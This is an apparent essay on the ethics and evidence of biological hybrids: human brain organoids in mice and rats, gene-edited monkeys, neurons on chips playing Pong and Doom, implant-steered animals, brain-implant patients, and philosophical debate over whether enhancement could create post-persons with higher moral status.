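The altered mice learned faster than ordinary mice to find the escape hole in a maze, to notice that an object had moved, and to associate a sound or a place with an electric shock. Han and colleagues also gave some mice glial cells from other mice, and those animals did not learn faster, so the improvement came from something about the human cells, not from the injection or the extra glia.

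Ordinary mice can learn all of these things, so the experiment does not show a new capacity. The human cells in these mice were not neurons, however, which shows that the number of human neurons in an animal is a poor guide to how its abilities have changed.

### Human genes in monkeys and mice

Shi and colleagues used a virus to carry the human version of the gene MCPH1 into macaque embryos. Eleven monkeys carried the gene, but only five survived to be tested. In the memory test, a monkey saw an image, waited, and then had to pick out the same one. The altered monkeys remembered better and responded faster than ordinary macaques, although their brains were no larger. With so few animals, one or two quick monkeys could account for much of the difference. Meng and colleagues made macaques that carried SRGAP2C, a gene that only humans have among living species. These monkeys were better at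 planning and carrying out movements.

Another gene found only in humans, ARHGAP11B, has a more visible effect on the brain. Heide, Haffner and colleagues (2020), in *Human-specific ARHGAP11B increases size and folding of primate neocortex in the fetal marmoset*, put it into marmosets, small monkeys whose brains are normally almost smooth. The fetuses grew a larger, partly folded neocortex, the outer part of the brain that most distinguishes human brains from those of other mammals. The team removed the fetuses about fifty days before birth because it could not foresee how the gene would affect a monkey's mind after birth. The experiment therefore did not test whether the gene changes what a monkey can do.

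Xing, Kubik-Zahorodna and colleagues (2021), in *Expression of human-specific ARHGAP11B in mice*, found that adult mice with the human gene ARHGAP11B had a larger neocortex, more flexible memories and less anxiety than ordinary mice.

Two 2025 studies of gene-edited mice followed the same pattern. Tajima and colleagues gave mice the human form of a protein called NOVA1, which differs from the mouse form by one amino acid. This changed the pups' squeaks and the calls adult males made to females. Liu and colleagues gave mice a human stretch of DNA that controls when a growth gene is active, and the animals' brains grew about 6.5% larger. Nobody has shown that the mice with changed calls communicate anything that other mice don't, so the change is not evidence of a step towards speech.

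### Human neurons in rats

Human neurons can carry signals that an animal uses. In *Maturation and circuit integration of transplanted human cortical organoids*, Revah, Gore and colleagues (2022) placed human organoids into the part of the cortex that handles touch in rats three to seven days old. About two months later, brain scans showed a graft in 81% of 72 animals. The grafts grew ninefold in three months. At seven to eight months, the total branch length of their neurons was about six times that of neurons of the same age grown in a dish.

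Some of the human neurons responded when the researchers moved the rats' whiskers. The team also made these neurons sensitive to light and trained rats to expect water when a light activated the graft. The rats learned to seek the water, which The Transmitter's *Human cortical organoids forge functional circuits in rat brains* describes as the transplants influencing behaviour. Rats can also learn to respond to stimulation of their own neurons, so the human cells gave them a new signal but not a new kind of ability. The team found no problems with the rats' movement or memory, and 74% of the rats were still alive a year after the transplant.

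The grafts were limited partly because human neurons mature slowly. According to The Transmitter's *In vivo veritas*, human cortical neurons take years to mature fully, while mouse neurons take a few weeks, and transplanted neurons mature at their own species' pace. The rat's neurons have therefore made most of their long connections before the human cells are ready to make any.

### Mice with a mostly human cortex

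One way around this is to remove the competition. The Transmitter's *Is it time to worry about brain chimeras?* describes how researchers first did this with donor cells from other mice. Two later teams made mouse embryos that could not grow certain neurons, then added rat stem cells. The rat cells formed the missing structures and took over their functions. In one experiment, they helped the mice find food by smell.

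In the mice that Kaganovsky and colleagues described in *Nature* in September 2026, the replacement cells were human. Genetic changes killed many of the cells that would normally form the cortex and hippocampus, according to Hindustan Times' *Scientifically Speaking*. Only 2% of the cortex formed, and most of the hippocampus, which is important for memory, was missing. These "apallial" mice, as the team calls them, had lost about half their brain volume, but Live Science's *Scientists shrank mice's brains and replaced the missing tissue with human 'organoids'* quotes the senior author, Sergiu Pașca, as saying that nobody could tell by looking at them.

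Other mice from the same line became "xenocortical", meaning they received a foreign cortex. EconoTimes' *Human Grafts Made Up 91.9% of Engineered Mice’s Cortical Tissue* (2026) reports that researchers injected four organoids, each 30 to 60 days old, into pups that were typically 10 days old. Two months later, scans showed a graft in 86.2% of 29 mice. In a separate group of 14, the grafts grew 4.7-fold over the next month. After three months, human tissue made up 91.9% of the cortical volume in the seven mice measured.

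That last figure makes the mice sound more human than they are, because it compares the graft with the little mouse cortex that remained. The engineering removed about 14 million mouse neurons and the transplants added about 4 million human ones, according to the US broadcaster NPR. A normal mouse brain has roughly 70 million neurons, most of them outside the cortex, so human cells probably made up less than a tenth of the neurons in the altered brain.

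The human tissue was also immature. Starr (2026), in *Scientists Grew Human Brain Tissue Inside Mice. Here's What Happened*, compares the tissue after about six months to the cortex of a human fetus halfway through pregnancy. It lacked the layers of a mature cortex, but it produced several kinds of neurons that are hard to grow in a dish. Some of these resembled von Economo neurons, unusually long cells found in a few regions of the human brain. Some human nerve fibres reached the mouse's spinal cord.

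The team compared the grafted mice with ordinary mice and with apallial mice that had no graft.

| Test | Apallial mice without a graft | Mice with a human graft |
|---|---|---|
| General movement | Broadly normal, with subtle fine-motor problems | Broadly normal, with some differences in coordination |
| Memory in a Y-shaped maze | No better than chance | Better than chance, like ordinary mice |
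| Contact with other mice | Subtle problems | Better than without a graft |
| Pulling away from heat or touch | Like ordinary mice | Like ordinary mice |
| Time in the centre of a dark chamber | More than grafted mice | Less than both other groups |
| Walking after five hours of low oxygen | No comparable change | More time with three or four paws on the ground |

The maze test relies on mice's usual preference for exploring an arm they have not just visited. To do this consistently, a mouse has to remember where it has been. The grafted mice seem to have regained some of this ability, which ordinary mice already have. Pașca told Live Science that the team had seen no new properties emerge. IBTimes Australia's *Stanford Scientists Create 'Xenocortical' Mice With Human Brain Tissue* describes the grafted mice as generally comparable to normal ones after three to six months.

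### What the graft does for the mouse

Pașca thinks the human cells may be helping to restore what the mice had lost. The neuroscientist Simon Schäfer is more doubtful. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on human derived brain organoids in mice*, he says the study documents well how the cells joined the mouse's brain anatomically, but doesn't show that they work as part of it. Fibres run in both directions between the graft and the rest of the brain. The two need such connections to work together, but the connections could exist without carrying anything useful. The graft's activity was also more like that of developing tissue than of a mature cortex.

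Moritz Helmstaedter, who maps the wiring of brains at a Max Planck institute in Frankfurt, calls the mice a highly artificial construct. He says scientists do not yet know enough to tell whether the tissue reproduces properties of a human brain or only resembles one superficially. If he is right, a change in the mice's behaviour might reveal little about what human neurons do in people.

The maze results do not settle whether the graft works as part of the brain. EconoTimes notes that the study leaves open whether electrical activity in the graft reached the mouse's own circuits, and whether the human neurons were necessary or sufficient for any particular behaviour. The growing tissue might instead help by releasing substances that keep nearby mouse neurons healthy, or by filling an empty space and so supporting the surrounding brain. None of the three groups in the maze had received a graft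 of mouse cortex instead of human cortex. That kind of comparison, which Han and colleagues used with glia, would show whether it matters that the tissue is human.

The low-oxygen experiment is better evidence that the graft affects behaviour. The researchers lowered the oxygen gradually over an hour and then kept it at 5% for five hours. Two days later, only the grafted mice walked differently, and their human tissue showed signs of injury. The graft may have been helping the mice to walk until it was injured. But injured tissue can also swell or fire abnormally and disturb the healthy tissue around it, so the graft could have impaired their walking without ever having helped it.

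Schäfer's doubts seem justified for the memory results. They also matter ethically, because a mouse might have human neurons that contribute nothing to its thinking. On the view that higher capacities raise moral status, the number of those neurons would then be irrelevant to the mouse's status.

### Why the team stopped at six months

The researchers ended the experiments when the human cells were about six months old. Nita Farahany, a law professor and philosopher who served unpaid on the study's external ethics board, told NPR that they wanted to stop before the cells could form a connection that human development researchers treat as a hallmark of consciousness. She agreed with the decision but said the cutoff raised questions, such as whether an animal on its way to consciousness has different interests or rights.

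Scientists usually give this role to the connection between the cortex and the thalamus, which relays signals from the senses. In a human fetus, the connection forms at around 24 weeks. If the team had this connection in mind, the 2022 rats had arguably passed the line already. Revah and colleagues found that the thalamus sent signals to their human grafts, some of which they studied at seven to eight months. Those grafts were small parts of otherwise intact rat brains, so this may have seemed less troubling.

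The limit also makes most sense as a precaution about the graft. An ordinary mouse is almost certainly conscious long before six months, and an apallial mouse may be too if a basic form of consciousness does not need a cortex. If it is, the question is whether the graft adds to or changes what the mouse already experiences. This limit, based on human fetuses, cannot show whether it does, because no fetus has a cortex attached to the mature nervous system of another species.

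### Reading distress in an altered animal

Lavazza thinks changes in these animals' capacity to suffer are a more immediate problem than the usual question of whether human cells make them cleverer. The engineering removes parts of the brain that may help a mouse suffer and show that it is suffering, and then the graft changes the brain again as it grows. He therefore argues that researchers should not treat sentience as fixed by the animal's species. The mouse might suffer more as the graft matures, suffer just as much but lose the usual ways of showing it, or have unfamiliar experiences that nobody knows how to interpret.

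The heat and touch tests show why this is difficult. All the groups of mice pulled away in much the same way, but withdrawal can be a reflex. Even an animal whose spinal cord has been cut off from its brain can pull its foot away from something painful. We would therefore expect similar withdrawal whether the groups felt the same pain or one group felt much more than the others, or none at all.

Lavazza also reports a commentary by Farahany and Anil Seth, who point out that the grafted mice spent less time in the centre of a dark chamber than either of the other groups. They also stood on their hind legs less often than ordinary mice. Scientists usually treat both behaviours as possible signs of anxiety. In the maze, the graft seems to have brought the mice closer to normal, but in the chamber it moved them away from both comparison groups. The chamber result may matter more for the animals'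 welfare than any other reported result.

These behaviours may still have nothing to do with fear. A mouse with poor coordination might stand up less because it is unsteady, and one that finds its way badly might keep to the walls because they are easy to follow. Other common welfare checks have the same problem. Damage to the hippocampus alone makes mice burrow less and build worse nests. A poor nest could be a sign of illness or pain in an ordinary mouse, but an altered mouse might just have trouble building one.

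Researchers could learn more by changing the suspected cause. If a painkiller made a hunched mouse move and eat normally, pain would probably be the cause of the hunching. If a drug that reduces anxiety in ordinary mice brought the grafted mice back to the centre of the chamber, fear would become a more plausible explanation. These tests are imperfect because a graft might also change how a drug acts, but they depend less on how the animal normally expresses itself.

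Farahany and Seth propose checking the animals at preset intervals, and Lavazza wants the criteria for stopping an experiment to become more cautious as the graft matures. He also wants researchers to count the harm of creating the apallial mice. The animals needed extra food and late weaning, and the team killed most of their littermates with an intact cortex to reduce competition for the altered pups. These harms are much more certain than any change in moral status.

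The problem might be smaller in monkeys, whose expressions and behaviour are more like ours. The Transmitter's article on brain chimeras notes that some genetically engineered macaques and marmosets already behave in ways that resemble anxiety and depression, and that people will recognise such behaviour far more easily in monkeys than in mice. But people may also be misled, because a calm-looking altered monkey would probably reassure them more than a calm-looking altered mouse would.

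### Whether worry about status is premature

When scientists at the Salk Institute told a 2017 conference about transplanting human organoids into mice, bioethicists were already asking how this might affect the animals' intelligence, Scientific American reported. Sceptics reply that these worries distract from what the experiments can actually do. A co-chair of a National Academies committee on the subject wrote the article on brain chimeras. The committee concluded that organoids or chimeras had little chance of soon becoming conscious, having emotions or feeling pain if they could not already, but its members wanted to revisit the question within a few years.

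The xenocortical mice seem to support the sceptics. The tissue has no layers, and H. Isaac Chen, a neurosurgeon who has transplanted organoids into rodents, told Live Science that a mouse's head cannot hold anything on the scale of a human brain. He thinks size and specialised regions working together explain much of what human brains can do. Lifespan is also a limit, because human cortical neurons take years to mature and mice seldom live much longer than two years.

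The sceptics' forecasts have been less reliable. The same article said that an animal brain made largely of human neurons was unlikely to exist soon. The xenocortical mice, whose cortex is over 90% human by volume, come closer to that than the article led readers to expect, though most of their neurons are still their own. Behavioural tests have been so rare that the lack of reported enhancements in earlier experiments is only weak evidence that there were none.

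In *Human Brain Organoid Transplantation* (2024), Alexandre Erler replies that the sceptics set an implausibly high standard for granting an animal full moral status. If only a mind much like an adult human's qualified, no foreseeable chimera would come close, and worrying about status would look premature. Erler draws on DeGrazia's idea of a "borderline person", a being that has some of a person's capacities without clearly being one. DeGrazia has suggested that great apes may be borderline persons. Erler adds that the standard should be consistent with existing rules on animal research, which in many countries protect great apes much more strongly than monkeys.

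Suppose human neurons gave a macaque the mental abilities of a chimpanzee. It would not think like a human, so by the sceptics' standard its moral status would not have changed in the way that matters. Yet a country that forbids harmful experiments on chimpanzees because of their abilities would struggle to explain allowing them on this macaque. Erler also thinks smaller enhancements, particularly in rodents, raise ethical questions of their own, even if the animals stay well below full moral status.

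A sceptic could answer that the special protection of apes is a mistake, or that it rests on their close kinship with humans rather than their capacities. The first answer would be unpopular, and the second abandons the claim that moral status depends on capacities. Erler's argument therefore seems strong against anyone who accepts both capacity-based status and the protection of apes. But it does not show that any existing enhanced animal is close to qualifying for that protection. The macaques with human genes have better memories than other macaques, but this falls far short of having an ape's mind.

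The sceptics' best evidence also comes mostly from mice. A monkey has a larger skull and a longer life, and according to the article on brain chimeras, its neurons mature at a pace closer to that of human neurons. Hongkui Zeng, a neuroscientist at the Allen Institute in Seattle, expects that human neurons could survive longer in monkeys and form more meaningful circuits. Pașca currently sees no justification for putting human organoids into monkeys, and Hindustan Times reports that he considers repeating the mouse experiment in a primate a clear red line. It would be reasonable to think that worry about enhanced status is premature for mice but not for primates, and that decisions about primates should come before anyone makes such an animal.

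### Silencing the graft

One experiment could resolve much of the dispute over the xenocortical mice. Before the transplant, researchers would give the human cells a gene for a receptor that responds only to a particular drug. The drug would then quieten the human neurons for a few hours without affecting the mouse's own. Each mouse would run the maze twice, once after receiving the drug and once after a placebo injection, so that researchers could compare its two performances. They would also give the drug to mice whose grafts lacked the receptor, to check whether it affected memory in some other way.

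If the mice fell back to chance when the graft was silenced, their memory would depend on the human neurons' activity at the time, and Schäfer's main doubt would be answered. If they did just as well, the graft was probably helping in some other way, such as keeping nearby cells healthy while the brain developed. A middle result would be harder to interpret, because the mouse's brain has grown up with the graft, and suddenly silencing the graft might disturb other circuits even if it never stored a memory.

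The researchers should run the same test in the dark chamber. If the grafted mice returned to the centre while their human neurons were silent, the graft's activity would be causing them to avoid it, and the researchers would have strong reason to find out whether it was making them afraid. They could let each mouse choose between a place where it had received the silencing drug and one where it had received the harmless injection. If a mouse kept returning to the place where it had received the drug, that would be some evidence that it felt better with the graft switched off.

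## Whether neurons joined to electronics can have welfare

The human tissue in the xenocortical mice became part of an animal that could probably already feel, whereas neurons on a chip are not part of any animal. If these neurons have welfare, meaning that things can go well or badly for them, it must arise from the cells and the electronics alone. A rat or a person with a brain implant certainly has welfare, so the difficulty there is working out how the device affects it.

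### How a dish of neurons played Pong

In 2022 the Australian company Cortical Labs and its academic partners reported that neurons in a dish had learned to play the video game Pong, in which a player moves a paddle to hit a ball. *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) describes how they grew a flat layer of mouse or human cortical neurons on a chip covered with electrodes, a system they called DishBrain.

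Eight electrodes carried information about the ball. The position of the active electrode showed where the ball was relative to the paddle, and the rate of its pulses, from 4 to 40 a second, showed how far away the ball was. A computer compared the neurons' activity in other areas of the chip and moved the paddle up or down accordingly.

After a hit, every electrode delivered the same brief burst. After a miss, the neurons received four seconds of unpredictable stimulation, and the next ball started in a random direction. The researchers based these signals on the free energy principle, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory that neural systems act to make their inputs more predictable. If the theory is right, the network should change its activity in ways that avoid misses.

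The neurons improved only a little. The blog post *Did Brain Cells on a Chip Really Learn to Play Doom?* reads the paper's charts as showing that the average rally rose from 0.7–0.9 hits in the first five minutes to 1.0–1.1 in the next fifteen. The neurons still missed the first ball about half the time. Chips without cells, simulated noise and neurons given no information about the ball did not improve.

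Another experiment showed that the feedback mattered. When the researchers replaced the unpredictable signal with silence, or let the ball keep bouncing after a miss, the neurons did not improve significantly during a session. Even with the full feedback, they seemed to start learning over again each session.

The blog post suggests that the neurons' behaviour can be explained without assuming they disliked the unpredictable signal. Connections between neurons grow stronger when the same patterns of activity keep occurring together, and random stimulation provides no consistent pattern to strengthen them. The network therefore drifts towards activity that brings more regular input, which could happen whether or not anything felt unpleasant.

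### What the authors meant by "sentience"

The paper's title says that the neurons "exhibit sentience". Kagan and colleagues defined sentience as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. This definition doesn't require feelings, and a thermostat that learns when its owners come home would arguably meet it.

Thirty scientists objected in Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues (2023), *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish*, which described a widespread negative reaction among researchers. The DishBrain team replied in Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023), *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*. They deny that they used the terms without support or oversold the work. They say they meant "sentience" in a modest, technical sense, just as their theory uses "surprise" for a mathematical quantity. They agree that misunderstandings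 should not drive ethical debate, and suggest that papers include glossaries.

A glossary would help specialists, but most people will only see the headline. The critics seem right to object to the word "sentience", because it is the usual term for what makes an animal's suffering matter, and the experiment showed learning but did not test for feeling.

### The CL1 and Doom

Cortical Labs began shipping a commercial version, the CL1, in 2025. Jacobs reports in *This $35,000 computer made of living human neurons can run Doom* that the CL1 keeps human neurons alive for up to six months and that the company shipped a first batch of 115. Customers can also use the neurons through a cloud service.

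It is unclear how much of a hybrid system's performance comes from its cells. In Schottlender, Volkova and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks*, a CL1 culture helped to tell handwritten zeros from ones, with 95.6% accuracy in its best session. But the researchers had first trained a program to recognise the digit from the neurons' responses, and that program was already right 91.9% of the time before the neurons received any feedback. With four types of image instead of two, accuracy fell to 50.6%.

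The question is harder to answer for the roughly 200,000 neurons that "played" the shooting game Doom in a 2026 demonstration. A learning program controlled how the neurons were stimulated, based on what was happening in the game. A second program, the decoder, converted their activity into moves such as turning or firing, but the character often died.

The project's programmer argues in Cole, *doom-neuron*, that the cells were learning. When he replaced their signals with random ones or removed them, the system stopped learning. When he froze the program that stimulated the cells, the system still improved. The first result shows that the software needed the cells' signals, but it could have needed them even if the cells weren't learning. The second is better evidence, but Cole's default settings let the decoder keep changing, so the decoder could have caused the improvement unless he froze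 it too.

Press reports have not settled how much the neurons contribute to playing Doom. Buntz (2026), in *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence*, cites Cole's warning that the decoder tends to take over, but Cole was describing an optional decoder more complex than the one used in the video. Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom* reports that the cells and algorithm together beat the algorithm alone, but gives no figures.

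In *We ran the Doom neuron experiment 601 times in the cloud* (2026), Buntz describes running the software without any living cells. In the main set of runs, the character passed a survival threshold in 27% of games with the signal intact, 7% with random signals and 8% with none. Buntz concludes that the decoder's output depended on its input. But any learning in those runs took place in the software.

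A simpler task provides stronger evidence. Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Neurocomputation*, had neurons steer a simulated creature towards food on a six-by-six grid, using a signal that gave the rough direction of the food's smell. The surrounding software stayed fixed during each trial, so it could not have done the learning. After trying 1,296 combinations of settings across 26 cultures, the team found 12 that consistently produced learning. Chips with nutrient fluid but no cells showed almost no learning.

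The best cultures scored 18–25% higher than a standard learning algorithm given the same 150 moves to learn from. That is few for such an algorithm, and a simple rule for following the smell would probably have beaten both. Cortical Labs employees also helped to run the study. It is still good evidence that neurons in a dish can learn a simple task.

### Whether learning gives the neurons moral status

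Brett Kagan, the company's chief scientific officer, thinks a culture is less complex than an insect. He compares asking whether it likes Doom to asking whether a computer likes its reward function. *The Technology, Opportunities and Challenges of Synthetic Biological Intelligence*, which Kagan wrote with Gyngell, the philosopher Julian Savulescu and others, argues that even human-like intelligence would not by itself give such a system moral status. It cites blindsight, in which people with brain damage respond to objects they say they cannot see. If people can do this without any visual experience, a dish of neurons could play a game without any experience at all. On the view the paper discusses, moral status depends on the capacity for a wide range of good and bad experiences.

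Skill at Pong is indeed not evidence of feeling, but nor is a lack of skill evidence against it, since a newborn baby would play badly and can certainly feel pain. The better reason to doubt that these neurons can suffer is that they form a thin layer of mostly cortical cells, without the body or the deeper brain structures that help produce pain and emotion in animals. Kagan and colleagues acknowledge that the more sophisticated networks needed for human-like intelligence might also support richer experiences.

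They oppose obstructing the research with precautions that give too little weight to its benefits. Neurons in a dish could replace some animals in drug tests, and those animals can suffer. According to the paper, Kagan works for Cortical Labs and owns shares in it. This is a reason not to let the company decide when its own products need protection, though it does not make the argument wrong.

Even people who doubt that the CL1 can suffer have a reason to limit commercial use early. Once customers rely on living neurons, a company that stopped selling a more advanced culture because it might feel something could lose business to one that carried on. Factory farming has continued on a vast scale even though most people accept that farm animals suffer. Limits would also be easier to introduce now, while few companies would lose money. *Living computers forge a 'hive mind' and work together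 to outsmart AI* (Thompson, 2026) reports that Cortical Labs has already linked 15 CL1s into one system, which performed better on learning tasks.

Drug research and entertainment may also deserve different treatment. Kagan told The Spectator that the company questions itself to make sure its work serves the greater good, and the magazine asked what playing Doom had to do with that. One answer is that the game tests whether the technology works. That might justify a demonstration, but not selling games that run on neurons if the neurons might suffer.

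A ban on the CL1 would be hard to defend on present evidence, especially if it led researchers to test drugs on animals again. It seems more reasonable to agree now on which changes would trigger a review, such as adding tissue that processes pain or replacing the flat layer of neurons with large organoids.

### Animals steered by implants

In 2002 Sanjiv Talwar, John Chapin and colleagues steered rats by remote control. They placed electrodes in the brain areas that receive signals from each rat's left and right whiskers, and another in a bundle of nerve fibres involved in reward. An operator stimulated one of the whisker areas to cue a turn, then stimulated the reward fibres if the rat turned correctly. The rats climbed, and they crossed brightly lit open spaces that rats normally avoid.

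The fact that these rats kept working for the reward doesn't show that they were enjoying themselves, because an animal can want something intensely without liking it much. Eagerness can also be a poor guide to welfare. In experiments in the 1960s, some hungry rats starved because they kept pressing a lever for brain stimulation during the only hour of the day when they could eat.

The implant also makes fear harder to recognise. A rat that crosses an open space would normally seem calm, but a steered rat might be as frightened as any other and cross because the reward outweighs its fear. If the rat chose to return to the place where people steer it, that would not prove it was unafraid, since the stimulation might draw it back as a drug would. Its keepers could learn more by switching the device off for several days and checking whether the rat eats, sleeps and plays normally, and by measuring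 its stress hormones during steering.

Most of the recent work uses insects. A laboratory in Singapore steers large cockroaches with electric pulses to their antennae and other sense organs. The insects seem to react as if they had touched something. In 2025 Singapore sent ten of these cockroaches to Myanmar to help search for earthquake survivors. The same laboratory has controlled how beetles walk by stimulating their leg muscles directly.

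When a device drives an animal's muscles, the animal's movements are no longer evidence of what it wants. A beetle that would otherwise flee or struggle might walk steadily forward. The evidence that insects can feel is mixed, so the device may not be hiding any feelings, but researchers would have to turn it off to find out.

Philosophers would disagree about whether taking control of an animal is wrong in itself. On the sentience view, it matters only if the animal suffers or misses out on something good. On Shelly Kagan's view that any autonomy brings some rights, overriding a rat's choices could wrong it even if the rat felt fine. On his view, a device that offers rewards is less objectionable than one that moves the rat's legs, although a reward the rat could hardly resist would be almost as objectionable.

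### People with brain implants

A person with a brain implant has full moral status on every view considered so far. More than 100,000 people have received electrodes that treat the symptoms of Parkinson's disease and other conditions, and they still have the same feelings, self-awareness, ancestry and relationships as anyone else. The electronics don't raise a person's moral status, unless a large enough enhancement could do that.

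Damaging a patient's implant is worse than damaging the same device in its box because it also harms the patient. If someone maliciously switches off a Parkinson's patient's stimulator and the tremor returns, the patient is the main victim, whoever owns the hardware. This is true whether or not the implant is part of the patient. Smashing a diabetic's insulin pump is also an attack on the diabetic, though nobody thinks the pump is part of a mind.

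In "The Extended Mind" (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers described Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who relies on a notebook as other people rely on memory. They argued that the notebook is part of Otto's mind, and that interfering with such things might sometimes be morally like interfering with the person. The case for counting an object as part of the mind is even stronger for an implant that someone uses constantly and without thinking.

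This matters when a device's owner wants it back. Rita Leggett, an Australian woman with severe epilepsy, joined a trial of an implant that warned her when a seizure was likely. She came to feel that the implant was part of her. When the manufacturer ran out of money, she and her husband offered to remortgage their house to buy it, but surgeons eventually removed it. The company had a claim to the implant if it was only borrowed equipment, although the company still owed her care. But if the implant had become part of her, taking it back was more like reclaiming a donated kidney.

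Her loss was serious on either description. The second description adds a reason why money or a replacement might not make up for it. It does not mean that an implant must always stay in, since people may also choose to have parts of their own bodies removed.

An implant can also affect the judgement of the person deciding about it. In 2004, doctors in the Netherlands described a patient with Parkinson's disease who became manic when his stimulator was on and was bedridden when it was off. They judged him competent when it was off, so they asked him to choose then, and he chose to live with it on in a psychiatric hospital. A rat steered by an implant cannot make such a choice, so its keepers have to infer what it would prefer.

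### What would show that a hybrid has experiences

Neurons in a dish cannot describe their experiences, and they have no normal behaviour to return to when the electronics are off. *Embodied Neural Systems Can Enable Iterative Investigations of Morally Relevant States*, by Brett Kagan, Loeffler, Savulescu and others, proposes testing possible signs of consciousness in cultured neurons, animals and people. One such sign is criticality, a pattern of activity balanced between order and disorder. Criticality also appears in flat layers of neurons, especially when they are playing a game, so the paper concludes that criticality alone cannot show consciousness.

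That conclusion is reasonable, but it assumes that the flat layers are not conscious. Someone who thought they might be conscious could take the same result as evidence that they are. Comparing neurons in dishes with people can therefore rule out signs of consciousness that are too easy to produce only if we already have some independent idea of which systems lack experiences.

Several unrelated tests would provide more convincing evidence. Researchers could check whether neurons that had learned to avoid a signal in one game also avoided it in a new one, and whether they gave up more of a reward to avoid the signal as it grew stronger. They could then add a drug that makes pain bother people less without impairing their learning. If the neurons still learned well but gave up less to avoid the signal, it would be more plausible that a feeling explained their behavior. A program could imitate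 all of this, so the tests would be much stronger evidence if the tissue also contained circuits like those that make pain unpleasant in animals.

People with implants could provide another kind of evidence, because they can say what stimulation feels like. If doctors one day repair someone's brain with lab-grown tissue connected to electrodes, the patient could report whether stimulating the new tissue causes a sensation, and whether it is pleasant. A report of sensation would show that such tissue can contribute to the experiences of a whole brain, though the same tissue alone in a dish might still feel nothing.

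## Whether enhancement could create beings that matter more than humans

Enhancement through implants, gene editing or changes to an upload might produce a mind as far beyond ours as ours is beyond a macaque's. It would have to be far more powerful than a brain implant that treats Parkinson's disease, which doesn't change a patient's moral status. If people have higher moral status than macaques because of their mental capacities, such a being might have higher moral status than people. Philosophers call this hypothetical being a post-person and ordinary people "mere persons".

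A great mathematician has no stronger right to life than anyone else, so a post-person would have to differ from us in some way other than being very clever.

### Buchanan's single threshold

Allen Buchanan argued in "Moral Status and Human Enhancement" (2009) that there are probably no such differences. He follows the Kantian tradition, in which persons deserve respect because they can act on reasons and hold one another accountable. His argument has three premises:

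1. Any being with this capacity has the moral status of a person.
2. Having more of the capacity does not raise a being's status, which is why good and bad reasoners are moral equals.
3. Enhancement would only give persons more of the same capacity.

If full moral status depends only on passing a threshold of personhood, enhancement would produce better persons but not beings with higher moral status. *Can There Be Post-Persons* (Neiders 2015) compares this threshold to a driving licence, which gives good and bad drivers the same rights.

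Buchanan thinks anyone who believes in a moral status higher than that of persons should be able to say what a being would need in order to have it. He doesn't claim to have proved that such "post-persons" are impossible, and he warns against confusing "a failure of imagination with conceptual incoherence".

The third premise is open to doubt. Terrill (2021), in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Respect Post-Persons*, suggests that radical enhancement might bring entirely new abilities, such as those of the aliens in a Ted Chiang story, whose language is linked to a different experience of time. However, a new ability might have no more moral importance than the ability to read sheet music, so someone would still have to explain why it mattered.

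### DeGrazia's reply

In 2012 DeGrazia tried to describe beings that might matter more than humans. He imagines a genetically modified population in 2145 whose members are impartial whenever morality requires it and judge as well under stress as at leisure. They regard weakness of will as a psychological disorder and see ordinary people as haphazard moral agents.

DeGrazia argues that accountability comes in degrees. We expect a trained dog to come when called and a small child not to hit other children, though neither is a full moral agent. If we rank above dogs because we are so much more accountable, beings that surpassed us by a similar margin would have about as good a case for ranking above us. Anyone who bases moral status on respect for persons should therefore accept a second threshold above ours.

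DeGrazia tentatively prefers the alternative, which is to base moral status on interests and give every sentient being the same status. We would then be the equals of post-persons, but we could no longer claim a higher moral status than other animals.

Buchanan replied that even the cleverest dog isn't accountable for reasons. If a being can respond to reasons, we should reason with it instead of manipulating it, and we can hold it responsible for what it does. He doesn't see how being better at responding to reasons could have moral implications of comparable importance. He also thinks DeGrazia must either accept a separate moral status for every degree of accountability or say where the second threshold is. *Persons, post-persons and thresholds* (Wilson 2012) adds that DeGrazia's comparison assumes that persons are not all moral equals, which Buchanan denies.

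Buchanan seems right about the dog, which may come when called only because of its training. The child is a harder case for him, because a four-year-old can offer an excuse and accept a correction but is still much less accountable than an adult. His demand for an exact threshold also counts against his own view, because nobody has a good explanation of why the threshold for persons is where it is.

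### Douglas on weak thresholds

The Oxford philosopher Thomas Douglas thinks Buchanan's response fails. He distinguishes a strong threshold, above which no improvement in capacity affects status, from a weak one, above which moderate improvements make no difference but very large ones might. Either would explain why all existing people have equal status, because even under a weak threshold the differences between them could count as moderate. Human equality is therefore not evidence that our threshold is the highest.

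Agar, in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, illustrates weak thresholds with a language school. Students in the intermediate Spanish class vary in ability, and small differences don't affect which class they attend, but a student who improves enough moves up to the advanced class. Neiders objects that calling our threshold weak doesn't show that there is a higher one. Whether there is depends on whether beings simply have or lack the capacity that makes someone a person.

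Douglas accepts that creating post-persons might make it easier to justify harming ordinary humans, but he argues that this need not worsen the overall distribution of protection from harm. At present, humans have a lot of this protection and animals have little. If half of humanity became post-persons, they might gain some protection while the other half lost some. This may answer someone who objects to inequality as such, but the people who lost protection might reasonably ask why anyone was entitled to take it from them.

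### Agar's argument that post-persons are possible

Agar says we have failed to describe a higher status because we lack the capacities it requires. Anyone who truly understood the reasoning that made a being a post-person could do that reasoning, at least haltingly, and so would be a post-person too. Similarly, a mouse lacks the capacities it would need to understand what makes us persons.

Agar thinks moral statuses higher than that of persons probably exist. Rocks have no moral status, sentient animals have some, and persons have more. Practical reasoning, like mathematics, has no obvious upper limit. Since there are three levels from rocks to humans, he thinks it unlikely that there are no more in the unlimited range above us.

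This argument seems weak. A sheep can feel and a rock can't, so the step from rocks to sheep depends on a new capacity, and the step from sheep to persons may too. If so, the pattern suggests that a new kind of capacity can bring a new status, but it is no evidence that more of an existing capacity would.

### What a higher status would permit

Agar's second claim is that it would be wrong to risk making post-persons. He assumes they would treat us exactly as morality requires, so he worries about what morality would then allow.

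Most people accept that killing a few innocent people could be right if it were the only way to save a great many, as when sacrificing some workers at a nuclear plant would save a town from a meltdown. McMahan calls these cases supreme emergencies. He suggests that post-persons might be "more inviolable" than we are. To use an invented figure, if saving 1,000 ordinary people justified killing one ordinary person, it might still not justify killing a post-person.

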